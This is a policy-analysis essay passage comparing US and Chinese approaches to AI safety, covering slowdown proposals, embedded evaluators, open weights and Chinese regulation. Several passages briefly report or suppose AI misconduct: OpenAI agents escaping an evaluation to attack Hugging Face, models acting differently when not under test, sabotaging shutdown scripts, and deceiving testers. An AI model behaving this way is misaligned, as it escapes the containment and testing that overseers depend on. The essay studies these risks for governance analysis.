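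Some Chinese experts quoted in the press were more careful in their criticism than the editorials. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said technology companies had strong incentives to make AI seem more powerful and dangerous than it is, but that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

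### Would a slowdown serve American dominance?

Amodei provides much of the evidence for this charge himself. He wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Global Times quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". In another policy paper, Anthropic openly states that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

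Proponents answer that the American lead makes a slowdown possible. Suppose American laboratories are twelve months ahead. If they spend eight months on safety while Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, their lead shrinks to four months. If chip controls delay the Chinese laboratories by eight months, the Americans can do the same safety work and still be a year ahead. According to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

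This argument explains why Amodei combines safety with export controls, and it shows that controls can have a purpose besides dominance. But it is unlikely to reassure anyone in China. Chinese laboratories would have fewer chips either way, and they would have to trust American companies to spend the time gained on safety. The argument also depends on an American lead being good for the world, which Beijing disputes.

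Commercial interest is harder to assess. An opinion piece on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times group, noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before an earlier call to slow AI. It argued that the real risk was a few companies using fear of runaway machines to monopolise the technology. Western sceptics have made similar complaints. The timing is a reason to check Anthropic's claims independently, but a slowdown would also hurt the company, and the danger may be real even if the company has an interest in exaggerating it.

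The charge of containment is weakest when it covers every American position. Qi quotes experts who think the laboratories that want to slow down and the officials who reject a moratorium both aim to hold China back. If both positions are evidence of containment, no American policy could disprove the charge. Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its advantage over China, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a slowdown is meant to preserve that advantage.

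The charge also fits the July letter poorly. The letter mainly asks for an international effort, and the tools it discusses could slow American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. The charge of serving American dominance is therefore fair for Amodei's measures on chips and distillation, but it does not describe the slowdown itself well.

Even a slowdown that applies equally to both countries could favour the leader, depending on its design. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a capability measure and the best Chinese model scores 90. If both countries agree to improve by at most five points a year, the gap stays the same. If they instead agree not to exceed 110 until certain safety problems are solved, Chinese laboratories can catch up. China should therefore find a limit on capability easier to accept than a limit on the rate of improvement, though Amodei would find it harder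 to defend in Washington.

An AI slowdown would achieve much less without China's agreement. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's earlier proposal for a conditional pause concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to secure a mutual deal. The threat would work only if Beijing believed it would end once China agreed.

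China has given little sign that it wants to slow down. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes how China spent the year closing the gap with the United States and betting on open-source models. But People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published Zeng's advice to go slower, so its editors evidently consider this an acceptable thing for a scientist to say.

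### Evaluators inside the company or assessment by the state

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators from an outside body such as METR in AI companies, with roughly the access of an employee. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. China has not proposed anything like this. According to Channel NewsAsia, it relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

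An embedded evaluator could see a training run go wrong months before release, or discover that a model behaves differently when it doesn't appear to be under test. Chinese filing rules cover services for the public, so regulators there may never learn of either problem. But they can block a service from launching, while an evaluator whose access depends on a company's promise can only report its findings.

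Evaluators have also received less access than promised. The blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says they have not provided full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Their caution is understandable because their methods are worth a great deal to competitors, but it is a serious problem because the methods a company most wants to hide may be the ones an evaluator most needs to see.

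Anthropic does not want to rely on voluntary access indefinitely, and in June 2026 it proposed mandatory outside tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

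An American agency with that power would resemble CAC. The main difference would be that CAC's assessments developed around political content, while Anthropic would have the tests cover loss of control from the start. The thresholds on revenue and research spending would also exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model, whereas CAC's filing rule would cover that laboratory if it offered the model to the Chinese public.

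Neither system would be easy to use across borders. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to give American evaluators permanent access to its training runs, as would Anthropic to give CAICT such access. To verify a joint slowdown, the two countries would need evaluators both could accept, or evidence that could be checked without stationing anyone in a rival's laboratory. Amodei acknowledges that verifying compliance would be challenging.

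### Open and closed weights

Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep those of their leading models private. Part of the Chinese case for openness is that anyone who has the weights can test the model without the company's permission, study how it works inside, and adapt it for defence. Hugging Face, for example, used a model from Z.ai to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

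However, researchers cannot tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, which was the 2021 engineers' complaint about systems people cannot interpret. Nor can they learn from the weights what data a company used or what went wrong during training. An embedded evaluator could see those things, but only one or two organisations would have that access, whereas thousands of researchers can run tests on an open model.

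China Daily also presents open-source AI as a way for more countries to use advanced models without the limits imposed by companies trying to maximise profits. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Altman has named two major risks from AI: people losing control of it, and one person or company gaining too much power. Openness reduces the risk of concentrated power because no company can cut off a model that everyone has already downloaded, but that also makes the risk of losing control worse.

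If researchers discover after release that a closed model resists shutdown, its developer can withdraw it. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3 in this way, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to install it. TC260 acknowledges this problem with open models in its own framework.

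The suspension of Anthropic's models also shows why other countries like open weights. A hospital in Jakarta that had built its records system on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model because of a decision in Washington. For that hospital, other people's ability to recall the model is itself a loss of control, in the sense Chinese officials have in mind when they talk about chips being 自主可控 ("independent and controllable").

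Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent every kind of escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI and escaped during an evaluation, before any question of release arose. Private weights help most against people who would modify a model and against faults that appear later. Preventing escapes during testing depends on how well the developer contains the model, and a Chinese laboratory that intends to publish the weights needs the same containment until then.

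Some people who want to slow AI do not want to end open releases. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open source, but Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A reasonable compromise would be to test a model for loss of control before publishing its weights, because the release cannot be undone. Z.ai has already delayed a release over cybersecurity, and China's draft export rules could let officials require similar delays.

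### Do the experts largely agree?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. He is well placed to know, but his organisation works to bring such experts together, so he probably meets more experts who agree than disagree.

There is good evidence for his claim among scientists. In 2024, Chinese and Western researchers signed up to the same red lines on self-replication, power-seeking and deception. TC260 and Amodei both worry about AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. Even while criticising Amodei, Liu Shaoshan said that mature governance means "ensuring that humans retain ultimate control, regardless of who develops it", a principle Hubinger would probably accept.

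Chinese and Western engineers also recommend many of the same measures. Apollo Research advises companies to look at where they use an AI system, what it can act on and which permissions it has, because nobody can yet measure a model's tendencies reliably. It recommends giving the system only the permissions its task requires, as does TC260's appendix on agents. Apollo Research and TC260 both also recommend monitoring and emergency plans.

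Tse's claim is less convincing where priorities determine what happens. Two experts may agree that a model which sabotages its own shutdown script is dangerous, but if one thinks the company should hold back its next model and the other thinks it should fix the script and continue, they disagree about more than framing. Reporting habits also differ. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in a column carried by Jewish World Review. Outsiders therefore can't check for a risk at many companies, even when experts agree about it.

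The Chinese and American governments distrust each other even where their experts agree. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS describes this distrust spreading into AI safety itself. American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models and open-weight systems, while China's national vulnerability database classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Each government was treating the other country's AI as a possible weapon. Even if a Chinese and an American engineer made the same diagnosis of a faulty model, each would have trouble persuading officials at home to believe the other's report.

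## Does official concern change what China does?

Official concern about loss of control has changed what Chinese agencies study, write about and plan to test, but it has had much less effect on what companies must do. Some observers expect binding rules to follow, while others think Beijing is mainly interested in other things.

### What the observers disagree about

The best-known argument that concern is rising comes from the Carnegie Endowment and is modest. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, said that the safety of frontier models "appears to be a rising concern". Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May 2026 that he had asked people involved in the 2025 edition of the national framework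 what its new passages on control meant. They told him that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

MIRI claims more in its July 2026 memo. It asserts at the start that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017, and it presents the memo's quotations as proof of a desire to coordinate. But a government can want to coordinate abroad without changing anything at home, and the memo contains no evidence on spending or enforcement.

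By contrast, Alvin Wang Graylin gives a bleak account for Asia Society, based partly on private conversations at the 2026 Shanghai conference. He describes regulators focused on content and laboratories that treat safety as compliance, though he also noticed loss of control gaining attention in some safety institutions.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project criticises Sheehan and Singer, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville's team asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and instead praised the government's cultural policy. More recently, the *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) from the advocacy group Human Rights in China cited a study that found political requirements were increasingly embedded in the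 technical standards for generative AI.

Colville's test shows that content control works, but not whether the same regulators also worry about a model that resists shutdown. He also wrote two months before TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its framework. Graylin's evidence is more recent and harder to answer. But Paul Triolo attended the same conference, and in the same Asia Society report he describes a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking about safety. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me".

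Graylin and Triolo can both be right because they mostly describe different people. Graylin's more pessimistic findings concern the companies that train models and the officials who regulate them, while Triolo writes mainly about institutes that evaluate models and draft standards. Concern seems to have grown considerably at those institutes, but this matters less than it might because the companies and regulators decide what gets built and released.

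### AGI, or AI in every factory?

How much restraint to expect from China also depends on what it wants from AI. One common view is that Beijing mainly wants to put AI to work across the economy and cares little about AGI. The main evidence is the "AI Plus" programme, which Singer and Sheehan described in 2025 as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helps people across the system mobilise resources. Liaoning Province responded by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes the whole country as a live experiment in spreading AI quickly. The laboratories Graylin visited define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

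Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* rejects this view. It traces AGI from the 2017 national plan, which set a research target of AI that generalises well, to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. In 2023 the city government adopted measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". In August 2025 the State Council's AI Plus plan tied models and agents to milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It argues that Beijing does not need to choose between frontier research and wide use, because the first gives China technology that no foreign government can withhold and the second brings commercial returns and political legitimacy.

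The institute is solid evidence, since the state backed an organisation whose stated purpose is general intelligence. Other parts of the argument depend on how one translates 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose"). More than 120 companies entered a "general artificial intelligence" competition in Inner Mongolia in 2023, but it was for applications, and most entrants were probably not trying to build a machine that could rival people. The industry ministry's 2025 meeting discussed 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which already exist. The boldest statement Jamestown quotes, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, comes from Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming.

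Suppose other governments asked China to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in its own draft export rules. If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, the limit would hardly hinder that for now, because China's released models seem to be well below it and a smaller model is often enough for a factory. Beijing would be more likely to resist rules that slow adoption, such as requiring human approval for an agent's riskier steps. If AGI is a state goal, accepting the limit would be a real sacrifice, but a government that directs the work centrally could stop it more easily than one that has to persuade a dozen independent companies.

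The combination of the two aims that Jamestown describes would be the hardest to restrain, because customers would be waiting for each advance and their money would help pay for the next. If the application-first view is right, a race to superintelligence is less likely, but the passive form of loss of control remains a concern because it grows with use, which the AI Plus programme is designed to increase.

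Local incentives favour speed as well. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation, and social stability. An official could justify caution only on grounds of social stability, and probably only after something had gone wrong. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di advocates using subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. This would be hard to combine with strict limits on releasing models.

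### Does the Party fear for its own power?

A more cynical but more hopeful argument for restraint is that the Communist Party will limit AGI out of self-interest, because it could not control a machine that no human can control.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, supports this argument with a story he says Elon Musk told him about meeting Chinese officials in early 2023. According to *China's AI balancing act*, Newsio's repost of a 2024 CNBC article, Musk supposedly warned the officials that if anyone built AGI, a superintelligence, not the Party, would control China. Some of the officials, Tegmark says, had not thought of this, and less than a month later China issued its first AI regulations.

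The story is second-hand, and CNBC had no confirmation from Musk or the Chinese foreign ministry. The timing also fits poorly, because rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since March 2022 and rules on deepfakes since January 2023. The generative AI rules drafted in April 2023 were mostly about content, which would be an odd response to a warning about superintelligence. Musk may well have given such a warning, but the story is not evidence of why China regulates AI.

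There is better evidence that the Party dislikes rivals. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes a party-state that "does not tolerate independent power centers". Singer and Sheehan recount how, between 2020 and 2022, the authorities stopped Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the private tutoring industry. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, provincial officials reportedly began screening its potential investors, and some of its staff handed over their passports. In September 2026 the Bulgarian news site Vesti reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure.

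In nearly all these cases the Party was controlling people, such as owners, investors and engineers. An AI that obeyed the Party perfectly would not threaten its rule, however dangerous it was to everyone else, but one that obeyed Alibaba perfectly might. Fear of losing power therefore gives the Party good reason to supervise companies and check what chatbots say about Taiwan, and China does a lot of both. It gives leaders a reason to study alignment only if they doubt that a very capable system would obey even them.

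Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told CNBC not to count on the Party limiting its AI for fear of losing power, because similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expected China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology could do at home. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have become more relaxed about chatbots, because a chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

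It is impossible to tell from published texts whether China's leaders fear for the Party more than for humanity, and an official who did would be unlikely to say so. The claim that they do explains the rules on content well, but it explains less well TC260's passage on models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which has no obvious connection with ideology.

Job losses probably fit the Party's concern with stability better than loss of control over AI does. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fears of structural unemployment have spread from ordinary people to, as best he can tell, senior officials. The Party is also increasingly worried about the public's worry. This gives officials another AI problem to deal with, one their constituents already complain about.

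### Rules, money and staff

What the state and companies commit to addressing official concerns is a better test of those concerns than speeches. China has few binding rules so far. The mandatory standard on agents and the new export controls were still drafts in late 2026, and the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law gives companies no new duties. Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that CAC had not rushed to issue more hard law after its rules on generative AI, and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly framework. Geopolitechs also wrote that much of the academic debate on AI governance had little influence on policy.

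Official concern could change Chinese law even without a national AI law. Zhang Linghan argues in essays covered by AI Safety in China that the state can add AI provisions to laws it is already revising, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law. This approach suits self-driving cars, but it is less promising for a model that escapes from a laboratory, because there is no equally obvious law to amend.

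Regulators might soften a strict rule on loss of control before issuing it, as they did with the 2023 measures. CAC's April draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output, a standard no developer could have met. According to Singer and Sheehan, scholars held roundtables and published suggestions, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and by July the regulators had softened the text. Companies won these concessions on content, the subject the Party cares about most, so they would presumably have at least as good a chance with a danger that CAICT ranks as a medium-low priority.

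Spending on research into loss of control is harder to trace. The main works on both sides of the dispute give no figure for China, and neither Ant Group's unverified claim about its ethics staff nor the scientists' request for a third of research budgets supplies one. Research output is a rough substitute. In early 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* attributed a substantial share of Chinese papers on frontier safety to 11 groups. That is a small field, though the figure is old and does not show how large the teams are.

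The staffing of TC260's working group on AI safety is more encouraging. Zhou Bowen's four deputies there come from CAICT, the cybersecurity emergency team CNCERT, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to AI Safety in China. Other officials listen to these institutions, but the deputies' experience is mostly in conventional security, so they may be better prepared for an agent with stolen passwords than for a model that deceives its testers.

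Companies differ in their safety work. Judging by TechNode's description, ByteDance's new "AI data and safety" department works mainly on data. But Alibaba published a report in 2025 on how it aligns its models, how it attacks them to find weaknesses, and its tools for screening content, according to *AI Safety in China #20*. Graylin's phrase about safety as a "compliance obligation" therefore doesn't describe every company, although it may describe most of them.

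Several people at the laboratories told Graylin that American chip restrictions make the problem worse, because a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that want more chips. And some of the shortage is Beijing's choice. Julian Gewirtz, the former White House official, points out in the ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese regulators have forbidden purchases of Nvidia chips that the laboratories wanted.

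### Enforcement and the price of restraint

CAC actively enforces its content rules. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 the year before, and specialised teams audit how models answer politically sensitive questions, as Singer and Sheehan report. DeepSeek became more careful about politics as it became famous. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model up to that point.

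Nothing comparable exists for loss of control. The agencies responded to OpenClaw with warnings and advice, and registration for CAICT's tests is voluntary. Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but he finds little public evidence that it can demand access to another developer's model before release or that its findings automatically affect approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so if it had these powers, it would be judging its competitors.

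A sceptic would naturally conclude that Beijing isn't serious. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI is more hopeful about the same talks and thinks they could lead to more substantive breakthroughs.

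Follow-through may also be weak because nobody has the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, see a similar difficulty for the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence. Outside observers would struggle to distinguish an indifferent government from a concerned one that lacks a suitable agency. If Beijing gave CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory legal power to test models before release and they never used it, McGuire's explanation would become much stronger.

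China can certainly bear the economic cost of restraining its technology companies. It did so in the crackdown of 2020–22, again in 2023 when companies had to wait for the rules before releasing chatbots, and more recently when it blocked chip purchases to avoid giving Washington leverage. None of these decisions was about AI escaping control. The draft export controls come closest to a sacrifice for that purpose, because the laboratories could lose foreign customers, whose demand Graylin describes as their growth engine. But the controls would also keep China's best technology from its rivals, so it is hard to know whether Beijing would consider them a sacrifice.

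Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior executives in Chinese AI have generally not called for a slowdown as a safety measure. In December, Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) described Chinese experts who wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call the response of China's technology and policy communities scepticism rather than outright rejection, and find a similar response in the United States. That comparison is fair, since the US president calls the danger a hoax.

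Singer and Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy finds that the Party tends to loosen control when it thinks China is behind in technology and tighten it when it feels strong. By 2025 Chinese models looked strong, which favoured tighter control, but the economy was weak and venture capital for AI start-ups had fallen by almost half in a year, which favoured looser control. If this pattern holds, China will become more likely to restrain its laboratories as they catch up, and American measures to widen the gap would make restraint less likely.

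However, the control that returned in earlier cycles was mainly political and would not automatically extend to models that resist shutdown. Sheehan describes a sequence he calls "control, harness, govern", in which the state first manages how a technology affects speech, then spreads it through the economy, then deals with its wider effects. In May 2026 he thought China was only beginning the third stage with AI, and he cited the rule on AI companions, which concerns addiction and children.

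### How much can outsiders know?

All of these judgements rest on little evidence, because the people who make Chinese AI policy rarely explain it in public. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington, Sheehan heard conflicting accounts of the reaction in Beijing. Some contacts thought officials regarded it as one more cybersecurity problem that they had under control, while others found them "pretty shook". The contacts dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy, so both accounts may have been accurate.

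Much of the quoted evidence was also meant for foreigners. Most of the statements in MIRI's memo come from UN meetings, Davos, international conferences, diplomatic documents and English-language publications. The memo leaves out TC260's framework and the Politburo session of April 2025, which were addressed mainly to Chinese officials and companies and would have strengthened its case. It also dates the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association to June 2025, four months after its launch in Paris. Graylin's contacts were likewise speaking to a foreigner, a visiting American, and many of them wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions lists.

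Few people interpret China's AI debate for English readers. Many of those readers know CAICT's reports only through Concordia AI's newsletter or Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of Carnegie among its contributors. Colville points out that two scientists who helped with the content-heavy standard he criticises had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Outsiders depend on such contacts for information, but several English publications that agree may be relying on the same few conversations.

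Many of the interpreters also have a stake in the answer. MIRI wants an international agreement, which requires a willing China, and Concordia AI's work depends on cooperation being possible. CNAS writes about threats to American security, and Human Rights in China campaigns against censorship. The ChinaTalk issue with Sheehan and Gewirtz carried a job notice for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This funder expects to spend more on American–Chinese AI work, and ChinaTalk credits it with creating CSET. On the other side, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China has distorted the debate in both countries and crowded out meaningful policy.

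People with a stake in the answer can still be right, but what they report against their own interest deserves more weight. Concordia AI would benefit if Chinese concern looked strong, yet many readers learned from its newsletter how low CAICT ranks the risk.
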